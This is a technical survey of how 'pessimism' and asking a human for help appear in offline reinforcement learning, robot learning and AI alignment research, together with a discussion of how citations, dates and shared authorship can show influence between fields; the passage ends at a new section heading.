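# Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning, robotics and AI alignment: who influenced whom

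## What pessimism means in the three literatures

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns which actions to take from the rewards it receives. Pessimism in this field means choosing actions by a low or worst-case estimate of their value, given what the agent does not know. A related proposal has the agent stop and ask a person instead. Both ideas appear in offline RL, which learns from stored records, in robot learning, and in the alignment literature, meaning research (forum posts included) that aims to keep capable AI systems from acting against their designers' intentions. These groups may have learned from one another, drawn on the same older work, or reached the ideas separately. To trace the influence, one first has to know what "pessimism" refers to in each literature, because the word covers more than one method.

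### The basic terms

At each step, an RL agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. The state might be a robot's sensor readings and the action a motor command, or the state might be a patient's vital signs and the action a treatment (Steier, 2025, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*). A policy is a rule that maps states to actions. Its value is the total reward an agent can expect from following it. Later rewards are usually discounted, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ..., where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

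Most of the theory assumes a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an environment in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent usually does not know the probabilities that govern an MDP, so it has to work with hypotheses about how the environment responds to actions. This report calls such a hypothesis a world-model, while offline RL papers tend to use "dynamics model" or just "model". The term "world-model" is taken from an alignment paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), in which world-models may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the environment need not be an MDP.

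An ordinary, online RL agent can test its guesses by acting on them. An offline agent must learn a policy from a fixed dataset of states, actions, rewards and next states that another policy collected, without trying anything new. Older papers call this batch RL. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) discusses medicine as one example. Offline RL is appealing there because hospitals already have treatment histories, and nobody would let a half-trained policy experiment on patients.

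### The problem each literature faced

In offline RL, the problem is that the dataset covers some actions poorly. To improve on the recorded behaviour, a policy must depart from it, so the learner has to estimate what would happen if it took actions the records seldom show. Levine and colleagues attribute this difficulty to distributional shift, which occurs when the learner fits its estimates to one pattern of behaviour and then relies on them under another. Errors also compound, because one mistake leads to unfamiliar states where further mistakes are likely. Even if someone labels every recorded state with the correct action, the upper bound on the number of mistakes grows with the square of the task's length. If the learner can visit the unfamiliar states and get correct labels there too, the bound grows only linearly.

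A robot may instead lack information about what a person means. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, describe a robot that hears "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are several bowls on the counter, one of them metal. The language model that plans the robot's next step may still produce a confident answer. With more data about microwaves, the robot would learn to avoid the metal bowl, but it would not always learn which bowl the speaker meant. It can find that out by asking the speaker.

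The alignment researchers worried about disasters that nobody foresees. Cohen and Hutter observe that designers could hard-code an agent to avoid every bad outcome if they could define them all, but in a complex environment they cannot. A capable agent might therefore find a course of action that no rule forbids and nothing in past experience shows to be dangerous, and the first occurrence could be a disaster.

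### One choice, scored several ways

The simplest version of the setting has a single state and a single decision, and statisticians call it a multi-armed bandit. An agent has records of 100 trials of action A, with a mean reward of 0.6, and two trials of action B, with a mean reward of 1.0. It must now choose one of them permanently.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study a family of rules that score each action by its mean observed reward plus α/√n, where n is the number of times the action was tried and α is a constant that the designer picks. The rule is pessimistic if α is negative, optimistic if α is positive, and "greedy" if α is zero, because the score is then the mean reward alone.

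| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist (α = −1) | 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 | 1.00 − 0.71 = 0.29 | A |
| Greedy (α = 0) | 0.60 | 1.00 | B |
| Optimist (α = +1) | 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70 | 1.00 + 0.71 = 1.71 | B |

The pessimist's score is a lower confidence bound, which is an estimated value minus a penalty that grows as the data become scarcer. The designer chooses how heavy the penalty is, and with a multiplier below about 0.66 in place of 1, the pessimist would also pick B. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, derive the penalty from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true mean. For rewards between 0 and 1, k actions and n trials of the action being scored, the penalty is √(log(2k/δ)/2n), where δ sets the chance of error that the designer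 will tolerate. If δ is 1 divided by the total number of trials, as in their main bandit result, A scores about 0.43 and B about −0.23. No reward can be negative, so B's score means that two trials rule out almost nothing.

An action can have a perfect record by chance. Suppose every reward is either 0 or 1, and B gives a reward of 1 only half the time, which makes it worse than A. Two trials of B will both give 1 in a quarter of all datasets. With twenty such actions, at least one will look perfect more than 99% of the time, and a greedy agent will choose it. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls this spurious correlation: the agent chooses using the same dataset that produced the error, so it tends to select an action whose value it has overestimated. This can happen even when the dataset consists mostly of trials of the best action. Rashidinejad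 and colleagues prove that there are problems where the best action supplies over 90% of 500 or more trials and the greedy agent still loses, on average, close to 0.3 per decision.

The optimist's choice of B makes sense online, because if B is poor, a few more trials will reveal it and little is lost. An offline agent gets no further trials before it commits. Jin and colleagues describe the penalty in pessimistic value iteration, their method for many-step problems, as the online exploration bonus with its sign flipped.

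The mathematics of offline reinforcement learning does not require pessimism. Xiao and colleagues show that in bandits, pessimistic, greedy and optimistic rules with a suitably sized α all come within a logarithmic factor of the best possible worst-case guarantee. The rules differ on particular datasets. The pessimistic rule finds a good action if the records cover at least one well, but if they cover only bad actions, it picks one of those, while the optimistic rule picks an untried action. When the well-covered actions are a random subset, pessimism has the smaller bound on its loss at least half the time with two actions and at least nine times in ten with ten actions. The case for pessimism therefore rests partly on the belief that whoever collected the data was doing something sensible.

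### Planning for the worst world-model

A worst-case planner is cautious in a different way. It keeps several world-models, computes each policy's value in every one, and chooses the policy whose lowest value is highest. The number of trials affects a policy's score only indirectly, because the data determine which world-models remain credible.

In the earlier two-action example, with rewards of 0 or 1, an agent might start with three world-models and give each equal credence. In all three, A has a 0.6 probability of giving a reward of 1. B's probability is 0.9 in the first, 0.5 in the second and 0.1 in the third. After B's two successes, Bayes' rule raises the credence of the 0.9 model to about 76% and lowers that of the 0.5 model to 23% and the 0.1 model to 1%. An agent that averages over the three models values B at 0.80 and takes it. A worst-case planner that considers all three values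 B at 0.1 and takes A. If it discards the least credible model, B's worst case rises to 0.5, and the planner still takes A. It switches to B only if it considers the most credible model alone. The size of the set therefore controls how pessimistic the agent is. Cohen and Hutter's agent adds world-models in order of credence until their combined credence exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 95%, which here would mean including the top two.

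For a single decision, the two methods can coincide, because the penalty gives a lower confidence bound, which is the worst case over all the values in the confidence interval. Over several steps, they can differ. Suppose a plan takes action C and then action D, and two world-models remain possible. In one, C yields a reward of 1 and D yields 0. In the other, C yields 0 and D yields 1. The plan earns 1 under either model, so its worst-case value is 1. An agent that marks down each action separately, to the lowest reward it might yield, values both actions at 0 and therefore the plan at 0. That value is too low because neither model describes a world in which both actions fail.

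Offline RL papers described as "pessimistic" use both methods, so we can't tell from the label alone how an algorithm works. In *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, Uehara and Sun (2021) constrain the class of models and subtract nothing from the reward. If the true model is in the class, their algorithm learns a policy that competes with any policy whose actions the dataset covers, a condition they call partial coverage.

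Older research on risk uses the same phrases for a different worry. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish a worst case that comes from unknown parameters, as in the planner above, from one that comes from chance, which can arise even in an environment the agent knows perfectly. The difference can reverse the decision. With rewards of 0 or 1, A has earned 0 on 40 of its 100 trials, while B has earned 1 on every trial. An agent that scores each action by its worst recorded outcome gives A a 0 and B a 1, so it picks B. The survey also covers agents that subtract a multiple of the variance from the expected return. With a multiplier of 1 and the variance taken from the records, A scores 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 and B scores 1.0, so the agent picks B again. This score looks like a lower confidence bound because both subtract a penalty from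 the mean, but here the penalty falls on A, the action the agent knows best.

### Handing the decision to a person

A help-seeking agent can ask for help when it cannot tell from the records whether A or B is better. With a margin of 1/√n either way, the plausible values of A run from 0.50 to 0.70 and those of B from 0.29 to 1.71. These ranges overlap, so the agent asks. If a person who knows that B is reliable says so, the agent takes B, which neither form of pessimism would have allowed.

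In the alignment papers, a mentor is a person or trusted policy that can choose the action when the agent asks. García and Fernández use "teacher" for much the same role, and note that the teacher may be a simple controller and need not be an expert in the task. The methods differ most in what triggers a request for help. Ren and colleagues' system, KnowNo, has a language model propose four next steps for the robot, adds a fifth option for "none of these", and scores all five. It keeps every option whose score is above a threshold. If one option remains, the robot carries it out, and if more than one remains, the robot asks a person to choose. Ren and colleagues use 400 worked examples to set the threshold so that the correct option is kept at whatever rate the user specifies. The aim is to reach that rate of success while asking for help as little as possible.

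KnowNo's procedure is not pessimistic in either of the senses above, because it neither lowers any option's value nor imagines the worst world in which the instruction might be given. An offline learner can be pessimistic and have nobody to ask. Pessimism and asking for help do work well together, because a pessimist that always picks A will never find out whether B was any good, and a mentor who sometimes picks B supplies the missing trials. Cohen and Hutter give their pessimistic agent a mentor because pessimism discourages exploration, but they chose to combine two distinct methods. The taxonomy of García and Fernández puts these on separate branches, with worst-case criteria under changes to what the agent maximizes and requests for help under changes to how it explores.

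### Naming what was passed on

Anyone claiming that one literature influenced another therefore has to specify which method passed between them: the penalty on uncertain values, the worst case over world-models, or the handover to a person. Papers can use the same word for different methods. Rashidinejad and colleagues and Cohen and Hutter both call their agents pessimistic, but Rashidinejad and colleagues subtract a penalty that depends on counts, while Cohen and Hutter take a minimum over world-models. Cohen and Hutter's alignment paper is closer in method to the offline RL paper that Uehara and Sun wrote a year later.

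Even that similarity proves little by itself. García and Fernández's survey included the formula for maximizing the worst case over a set of models five years before either paper's field adopted the word "pessimism", and the survey credits the formula to still earlier work. Two groups that use it may simply have read the same sources. A shared unusual detail, such as a particular rule for when to consult the mentor, would be much stronger evidence of influence.

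## What citations, dates and shared authors can show about influence

Two papers can come to resemble each other in at least four ways. In direct borrowing, the later authors learned the idea from the earlier paper or from someone who had read it. In common ancestry, both groups took the idea from an older work, possibly without knowing about each other. In independent invention, each group worked it out alone. In later contact, two groups start separately, one discovers the other, and their papers then draw on both lines of work.

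| Explanation | Reference lists | Dates | Authors | Stated motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct borrowing | The later paper usually cites the earlier one, or a survey that covers it | Outsiders could read the earlier work before the later authors had their method | Often a shared author, adviser or workplace | The later paper may repeat the earlier one's reasons or examples |
| Common ancestry | Both papers cite the same older work and need not cite each other | The ancestor comes before both, and their own order matters little | Similar training, perhaps no shared authors | Each group may adapt the idea to its own problem |
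| Independent invention | No citation, or one that describes the other paper as parallel work | Often close together, but years apart if the first paper went unnoticed | No link before the second paper | Each group gives reasons from its own field |
| Contact after separate beginnings | The first papers do not cite across the gap and later ones do | Citations start after both lines exist | Shared authors appear late | Separate at first, then overlapping |

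More than one of these can be true of the same two papers. For example, both groups might take the worst-case formula from the same earlier survey, and one might then copy the other's rule for when to call the mentor.

A paper's stated motive is the weakest of these clues. Authors write introductions for the reviewers they expect, so someone who took an idea from an alignment paper and submitted it to a machine learning conference might well justify it with hospital data. A difference in stated motives is therefore only slightly better evidence of independent invention than of borrowing.

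### How often people find the same thing separately

The sociologist Robert K. Merton thought that independent discovery was normal. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he argued that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are attending to the problem. He could point to some 150 cases that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had compiled in 1922. He had earlier made the bolder claim that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*). By 1963 he was also cautioning that historians count the people who made a discovery but usually don't know how many others worked on the same problem and failed.

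Merton's explanation makes independent invention harder to distinguish from common ancestry, because his independent discoverers all build on the same stock of knowledge. We can still distinguish the two by asking where the particular step came from. Two groups share a common ancestor if older work already contained the step, but they invented it independently if that work supplied only the tools they used to reach it.

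Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several estimates. In Warren Hagstrom's 1966 survey of academic scientists, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If people are on average halfway through a project, the risk for each project is about 2.5%. Hill and Stein (2020) had better data, because structural biologists deposit their protein models in a shared databank before publication. They found more than one team working independently on 2.9% of proteins. The rate for patents is much lower, at about 0.02% of successful applications, even if every dispute over who invented first is counted as a case of independent invention.

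Coincidences can also arise by chance. *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge* (Bikard, 2013) describes a model by Derek de Solla Price in which 1,000 blindfolded men each reach for one of 1,000 apples. On average, 368 apples stay untouched, 368 go to one man each, and two or more men grab each of the other 264. So about 42% of the apples that anyone finds are found by more than one man. That share falls to 2.5% when there is roughly one man for every twenty apples.

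These rates describe an idea chosen at random, but an inquiry into influence begins with two papers that already look alike. It has to compare how often coincidence produces such a pair with how often borrowing does, and the rate of coincidence is only one of those two quantities. Clancy also concludes that independent discovery is more common for ideas that people can see will be important. A short formula such as "maximize the worst case" is probably easier to discover independently than most results.

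Clancy's review includes evidence from the First World War, when scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85%. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) compared the titles of papers from the two camps and found that they grew less alike with each year of the war. The separated scientists drifted towards different topics instead of making the same discoveries in parallel. So if two literatures had no contact, a close match in detail would need explaining, and an obvious candidate is an earlier source that both drew on.

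Bikard built a large list of simultaneous discoveries by looking at how later articles cite them. He searched the references of 42,106 articles, published in 15 leading journals between 2000 and 2010, for pairs of papers that had no author in common and came out at most one calendar year apart. To measure how much the citations of the two papers overlap, he divided the number of articles that cite both by the number that cite either. If each paper is cited by 30 articles and 20 articles cite both, the score is 20/(30 + 30 − 20), or 50%. He kept pairs that scored above 50% and that always appeared side by side when cited together, for instance in the same bracket.

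This left 720 pairs, covering 578 discoveries, nearly all in the life sciences. The two papers in a pair appeared 1.8 months apart on average, and 267 pairs shared a journal issue. But side-by-side citation shows only that later authors treated two papers as equivalent, so the teams may still have been in touch. When Bikard asked ten of the discoverers how they had made their discovery, nine mentioned the rival paper unprompted. The tenth, asked why he had not mentioned it, said angrily that his idea had been stolen.

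Discoverers and their biographers are biased witnesses. Merton's rule of thumb is that when a biographer says a scientist cared little about priority, a fight over it tends to turn up a few pages later. In one of his examples, Harvey Cushing calls the surgeon W. S. Halsted indifferent to such matters, but some twenty pages later the same book includes a letter in which Halsted says he anticipated another man's work by about six years. When authors concede that someone else got there first, the concession is fairly credible because they give something up by making it. They give up nothing by claiming to have worked independently, so that claim needs other support.

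### What reference lists leave out

MacRoberts and MacRoberts (1986), in *Quantitative measures of communication in science*, examined papers and found that very little of what had influenced them appeared in their bibliographies. They were criticizing the use of citations to evaluate research, and they repeated the criticism in *The mismeasure of science* (2018). Eugene Garfield, a pioneer of citation indexing, was unimpressed, and in *Letters to the Editor* he called it a truism that individual articles do not cite all their influences. Even if the omissions average out over thousands of papers, as an evaluator might hope, that doesn't help someone who wants to know whether one group read one particular paper.

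Garfield's letter also includes an example of a researcher who didn't know about relevant work. In November 1987 the journal *Scientometrics* devoted a special issue to the MacRobertses' claims, and in 1996 Michael MacRoberts wrote that he had not been aware of it. If researchers can miss a journal issue about their own work, some missing citations do mean that the authors had not read the paper.

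Other citations are apparently missing only because one reference was enough. Four teams share the credit for discovering the opiate receptor, the structure on nerve cells to which drugs such as morphine bind. Susan Cozzens, whose case study Bikard draws on, examined 510 citations to at least one of the four discovery papers. She found that 269 of them, more than half, came without a citation to any of the other teams, even though the field broadly accepted the discovery as simultaneous.

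A citation does not always show influence either. Bikard notes that authors also cite to give credit, to invoke authority, to make a paper look better or to show which group they belong to. *How status of research papers affects the way they are read* (2022) describes a survey of 9,380 corresponding authors in 15 fields, designed to separate "substantive" citations, which strongly influenced the work, from "rhetorical" ones, which had little influence. Several earlier studies had argued that many citations, perhaps most, are rhetorical. A citation is therefore good evidence of borrowing if it is attached to the definition or proof step that the later paper uses, but not if it only appears in a list of ten related approaches.

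### What a missing citation is worth

This example uses illustrative numbers to show how much an omission should change our minds. Suppose borrowing seems as likely as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the chance of seeing the evidence if the authors borrowed, divided by the chance of seeing it if they did not.

If borrowers cite their source 80% of the time and, for simplicity, authors who did not borrow never cite it, a missing citation multiplies the odds of borrowing by 0.2/1 = 0.2. This lowers the probability of borrowing from 50% to about 17%.

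The idea may instead have reached the later authors through a survey. They might cite the survey and mention the original only 20% of the time, which makes the factor 0.8 and leaves the probability at about 44%. If the two routes are equally likely, the factor is 0.5 and the probability is 33%. A widely read survey can therefore make a missing citation much weaker evidence of no influence. For example, anyone who read García and Fernández's survey could have learned about both worst-case planning and asking a teacher without reading the original papers.

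Authors who reach an idea alone often find similar work afterwards and cite it, so a citation is useful evidence of borrowing but far from proof. If they do so 30% of the time, and direct borrowers cite their source 80% of the time, a citation multiplies the odds of borrowing by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, which raises a 50% probability to 73%. A missing citation multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29.

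Three papers by the same group that all lack the citation may provide little more evidence against borrowing than one such paper does. A group that writes three papers in two years tends to reuse its bibliography, and authors sometimes leave out work they know. Multiplying the factor across the three papers gives 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, which would nearly rule out borrowing, but that calculation assumes the three omissions are independent.

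### Which date, and which version

Nobody can borrow from a paper before having access to it, so dates can sometimes rule borrowing out. Publication dates are a poor guide, as one of Bikard's cases shows. Three teams found that immune cells called CD4 T cells help others, called CD8 T cells, respond when an infection returns. One team's paper appeared in *Nature* on February 20, 2003, and the other two appeared in *Science* seven weeks later, on April 11. The *Science* teams had submitted their manuscripts on January 13 and February 11, before the *Nature* paper came out, so they had not learned of the result from the published article. They could still have heard a talk or seen a draft, since the *Nature* team had submitted its manuscript on December 3.

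Machine learning papers have still more dates, because authors may post a preprint months before submitting to a conference or only after acceptance, and the proceedings come out later again. For a possible source, the relevant date is when outsiders could first read it, usually the first posting. For a possible borrower, it is the earliest date by which the authors can show they had the idea. Suppose one group posts a paper in June and another posts a similar one in October. The June posting could be the source, unless the second group had already submitted its paper to a conference in May with the idea in it. Authors often revise a paper between submission and posting, so the submitted text is better evidence than the submission date alone.

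Preprint servers keep successive versions of a paper, and reference lists tend to grow from one to the next. The first version is the best record of which sources the authors were ready to acknowledge when they announced the idea. If a reference first appears in the third version, the authors knew of that work by then, but they may have found it themselves, heard from its authors, or been asked by a reviewer to cite it. In the last case, the reviewer made the connection, and the citation is almost no evidence of where the idea came from. A late addition is consistent with independent work followed by contact, and also with borrowing that went unacknowledged until someone complained. Any claim that one paper does not cite another therefore has to name the version, because a different one may contain the reference.

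### Forum posts, insular fields and people who cross between them

Citation databases miss part of the alignment literature. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched Web of Science and Scopus, followed references outward from 11 influential papers, and reviewed the resulting 383 papers. They warn that their review leaves out discussions on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, websites they describe as central to some AI safety communities. If a roboticist took an idea from a post on one of these sites, a search of the same databases would probably not show the link. Finding it would require reading the robotics paper's own reference list, and even that may leave out the post, since authors may feel less obliged to cite a forum post than a conference paper.

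In *AI safety*, a statistical survey of publications up to 2019, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) noticed the same habit of leaving ideas in preprints, blogs and comment threads. They thought this habit made reinvention more likely, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

Neighbouring groups in AI can also be quite insular. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 into safety, ethics and a mixture of the two, and mapped who had written with whom. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-author links joined people in the same group. A safety author could be connected to an ethics author within five co-author links in 16.9% of cases, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. They also stress how few people connect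 the two groups, with the best-connected 1% of authors lying on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. However, the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network and would be there without any divide.

None of these three bibliometric studies measures contact between offline RL, robot learning and alignment research. Roytburg and Miller's comparison concerns safety and ethics, leaves out preprints, and counts co-authorship. People can read each other's work for years without writing together, and Roytburg and Miller say their result measures social and institutional separation, which need not imply a lack of intellectual exchange. For this report, their result is at most a reason not to assume that researchers on neighbouring problems collaborate just because they attend the same conferences.

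A low rate of collaboration doesn't rule out influence either, because a single researcher who writes an alignment paper one year and an offline RL paper the next can carry an idea across without citing anything. A shared author therefore shows only that an idea could have spread this way. Which way it moved has to be judged from the dates. If two groups began to collaborate after each had already published the idea, their collaboration shows only that they had contact later.

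### Shared words without shared ideas

Critics of the lists of multiple discoveries complained that many entries grouped together discoveries that shared only a name. Jacob Schmookler, whom Bikard quotes, pointed out that Henry, Morse and several others each invented a different telegraph. Yehuda Elkana proposed counting two discoveries as simultaneous only if they gave related answers to similar problems. Don Patinkin, who studied economists said to have anticipated Keynes, wanted a precise definition of the discovery and some sign that the supposed co-discoverers "really meant it". He did not count an idea that was outside their central message.

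Counting shared vocabulary has the same problem. In another study Clancy reviews, Painter and colleagues (2020) found 3,488 new technical terms in evolutionary medicine papers that later papers reused. For 197 of these terms (5.6%), more than one paper introduced the term in the same year. Clancy thinks this overstates independent discovery, partly because the same author may have written the papers. Two authors can also use the same term to mean different things.

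By Elkana's standard, the pessimism of Rashidinejad and colleagues is a doubtful match for that of Cohen and Hutter, because both the methods and the problems differ. Rashidinejad and colleagues address thin data, while Cohen and Hutter address unforeseen disasters. Uehara and Sun's method is closer to Cohen and Hutter's, but it is also meant for thin data. Patinkin's test would exclude a paper that mentions only in its last paragraph that the agent could ask a human. A search for shared words can also miss a real match. For example, a search only for "mentor" could miss García and Fernández's "teacher".

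## Before 2016: worst-case planning and learners that ask a teacher

RL researchers had published methods for both worst-case planning and asking a teacher by the late 1990s, so all three later literatures could have taken either idea from the same older work. But the early methods differ in what the agent treats as the worst case and in what makes it ask, and these differences help show which early method a later one most resembles.

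### The worst that can happen

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, complained that most RL researchers had ignored alternatives to maximizing the expected return. Heger's alternative was the minimax criterion, under which the agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return. In their 2015 survey, García and Fernández reproduce one of Heger's examples. One policy earns 311 + 2γ on average but can earn as little as 44 + 2γ, while another earns 310 + 2γ every time. An agent that maximizes the expected return chooses the first policy, risking a much lower return to gain one point on average, while Heger's agent chooses the second.

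Heger's learning rule is a variant of Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. Ordinary Q-learning moves the estimate part of the way towards each new result, so good and bad luck average out. Heger's version, Q̂-learning, keeps the lowest result:

Q̂(s, a) ← min( Q̂(s, a), r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) )

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and the inner maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Suppose an action gives a reward of 10 on 999 occasions out of 1,000 and 0 on the other. Q-learning will value it at about 9.99. Q̂-learning will value it at 0 as soon as the agent has seen the one failure, and later successes will never raise that value. A lower confidence bound behaves differently because its penalty shrinks as data accumulate.

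In a second 1994 paper, Heger proposed a milder criterion that ignores bad returns if their probability is below a chosen level α. With α at 1%, the action above is worth 10 again. Cohen and Hutter's agent also has an adjustable threshold, but it uses the threshold to discard world-models with little credence, whereas Heger's criterion discards rare outcomes.

Gaskett (2003) tested Q̂-learning in a simulated world with a cliff, where chance affected the results of the agent's moves. According to García and Fernández, the agent was so pessimistic that the method could do more harm than good. Gaskett's remedy was to mix the best and worst actions available in the next state, so that the agent learns from

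r + γ[(1 − β) max Q(s′, a′) + β min Q(s′, a′)]

where β runs from 0 (ordinary Q-learning) to 1 (always expecting the worst). If the best next action is worth 10 and the worst, stepping off the cliff, is worth −100, then with r = 0 and γ = 1 the value is 10 for β = 0, −1 for β = 0.1 and −45 for β = 0.5. So even a small β can make an agent avoid the cliff's edge. At β = 0.5, Gaskett's agent was about as pessimistic as Heger's, but it did sometimes reach the goal, which Heger's did not.

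This finding comes from one simulated world, in which the agent always took the action that looked best and relied on the environment's randomness to discover anything new. Cohen and Hutter repeat the finding in 2020 and credit the survey's description of it, so the survey helped bring at least one result about pessimism into the alignment literature. Others had reached a similar conclusion on other grounds. The abstract of *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* describes the worst-case criterion as typically too restrictive.

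### Robust Markov decision processes

Heger's agent guards against bad luck, even in an environment whose probabilities it knows. A robust MDP guards against errors in the probabilities themselves, which somebody has usually had to estimate from limited data. The planner looks for the policy π that achieves

max over π of min over p in P of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ...]

where P is the set of transition probabilities that the planner still considers possible, and the expectation depends on both π and p. One can picture a game in which the planner picks a policy and an adversary, usually called nature, then picks the probabilities that hurt it most. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, write the same game in terms of costs, so their planner minimizes and nature maximizes. They build P from data by keeping every set of probabilities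 under which the recorded transitions would not have been too unlikely.

Suppose a robot earns 100 points for delivering a parcel. It must get through a door to a junction, then take either a short corridor or a long one. The lowest credible probabilities below come from a 95% likelihood region, computed with the usual large-sample approximation.

| Stage | Successes in past runs | Estimated probability | Lowest credible probability |
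|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 90 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Short corridor | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Long corridor | 85 of 100 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The robot can also hand the parcel to a human courier at the start, for a certain 65 points. A planner that uses the estimates as given chooses the short corridor, values the trip at 0.90 × 0.90 × 100 = 81 points, and sends the robot. A robust planner, working backwards, chooses the long corridor at the junction because it is worth 77 points in the worst case and the short one only 63. It then values the whole trip at 0.83 × 77, or about 64 points, which is less than 65, so it uses the courier.

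That calculation assumes that the door and the corridor can both be worse than estimated at once. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) calls this assumption rectangularity, meaning that the probabilities for one state and action place no limit on those for another. If only one of the two stages could be worse than estimated, the worst case would be 0.90 × 77, or about 69 points, and the robot should set out. Rectangularity makes it possible to solve the problem one stage at a time. Without it, robust MDPs are NP-hard in general, so nobody expects a fast method that always works.

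The assumption also distinguishes robust MDPs from later related methods. The earlier plan, to take action C and then D, earned a reward of 1 in either of two world-models. A rectangular set made from those two models would include a world in which neither action earns a reward, so a robust planner would value the plan at 0. Cohen and Hutter take the minimum over whole world-models, which would give the plan a value of 1. Their formula has the same general form as the one for robust MDPs, but the standard algorithm for robust MDPs would not compute it.

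Iyengar tried the method on randomly generated problems in which an agent decides at each step whether to stop and collect a reward or pay to continue. At a confidence level of 95%, the robust policy was worth about 15% less than the ordinary policy if the estimated probabilities were right, but more than two and a half times as much under the worst probabilities in the set. Iyengar suggests that the two policies differed at only a few critical states. His worst case was limited to probabilities that the data left credible, which helps explain the contrast with Gaskett's result. His tests were preliminary, though, and one of his robust algorithms took nearly twice as long as the ordinary version with 500 states and almost five times as long with 2,000, whereas Nilim and El Ghaoui advertised robustness at "practically no extra computing cost".

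These two groups are a documented case of near-simultaneous work. Iyengar submitted his paper in December 2002 and, while preparing it, learned of a technical report that Nilim and El Ghaoui had written the same year. In the May 2004 revision, he says that he obtained his efficient method for sets based on confidence regions independently, but that they had it first. His concession that they were first is more credible than his claim of independence. Iyengar (2005) was nevertheless published first, in May, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, followed in that year's fifth issue of *Operations Research*.

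Both groups also cite Satia and Lave's 1973 paper on MDPs with uncertain transition probabilities and a 2001 report by Bagnell, Ng and Schneider that, according to Nilim and El Ghaoui, stated the robust recursion for the long-run problem without a proof. The short conference version of Nilim and El Ghaoui's paper does not cite Heger. Its reference list has only about nine entries, so the omission is weak evidence that they had not read Heger, but the list does place their work in operations research and control theory rather than in the RL debate about risk.

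At least one group combined worst-case planning with a fixed dataset around 2010. In *Towards Min Max Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues choose the sequence of actions with the highest worst-case return over every environment compatible with a sample of recorded trajectories. They assume that the environment is deterministic and that its dynamics and rewards change only gradually between nearby states. If a recorded action gave a reward of 5 and rewards can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, the same action 1.5 units away must give at least 5 − 3 = 2, so the guarantee weakens with distance from the data. This was a recognizable form of offline pessimism roughly a decade before it became a theme in offline RL, although Fonteneau and colleagues called it "min max".

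### The same formula turned upside down

Most theory of exploration relied instead on the optimism principle, under which an agent acts as if whatever it does not know will turn out well. The survey's example is Rmax, by Brafman and Tennenholtz, which divides states into known and unknown and gives the unknown ones the highest possible value. The agent therefore seeks out unknown states and either finds the reward or learns that it is not there. As it learns, fewer states keep that inflated value, so it eventually stops exploring.

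Sunehag and Hutter (2015) applied the principle to world-models. As Cohen and Hutter describe it, their optimistic agent keeps a finite set of world-models, values each policy by its maximum value across those models, and picks the policy with the highest result. Given the three equally credible models from earlier, the agent values B at 0.9, its best case, and tries it. Cohen and Hutter say that this agent directly inspired theirs, which replaces the maximum over models with a minimum.

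Iyengar had already defined an "optimistic value" alongside the robust one and remarked that every result in his paper still holds if the best case replaces the worst. Jin and colleagues made much the same move in offline RL when they flipped the sign of the exploration bonus. The change is so simple that the fact that both groups made it is little evidence of contact between them.

Optimism is safe only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. García and Fernández observe that a helicopter learning to fly cannot undo a crash, and they describe work by Moldovan and Abbeel that restricts an agent using a form of Rmax to policies that preserve a way back to where it started. Their survey relates this condition to "recoverable" environments, a concept from Ryabko and Hutter. The safe RL literature was therefore already citing Marcus Hutter's theoretical work five years before he and Cohen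 published their pessimistic agent.

### When should the learner ask?

The survey traces the idea of a program that learns from advice to John McCarthy in 1959. Later researchers had to work out when the program should ask for advice.

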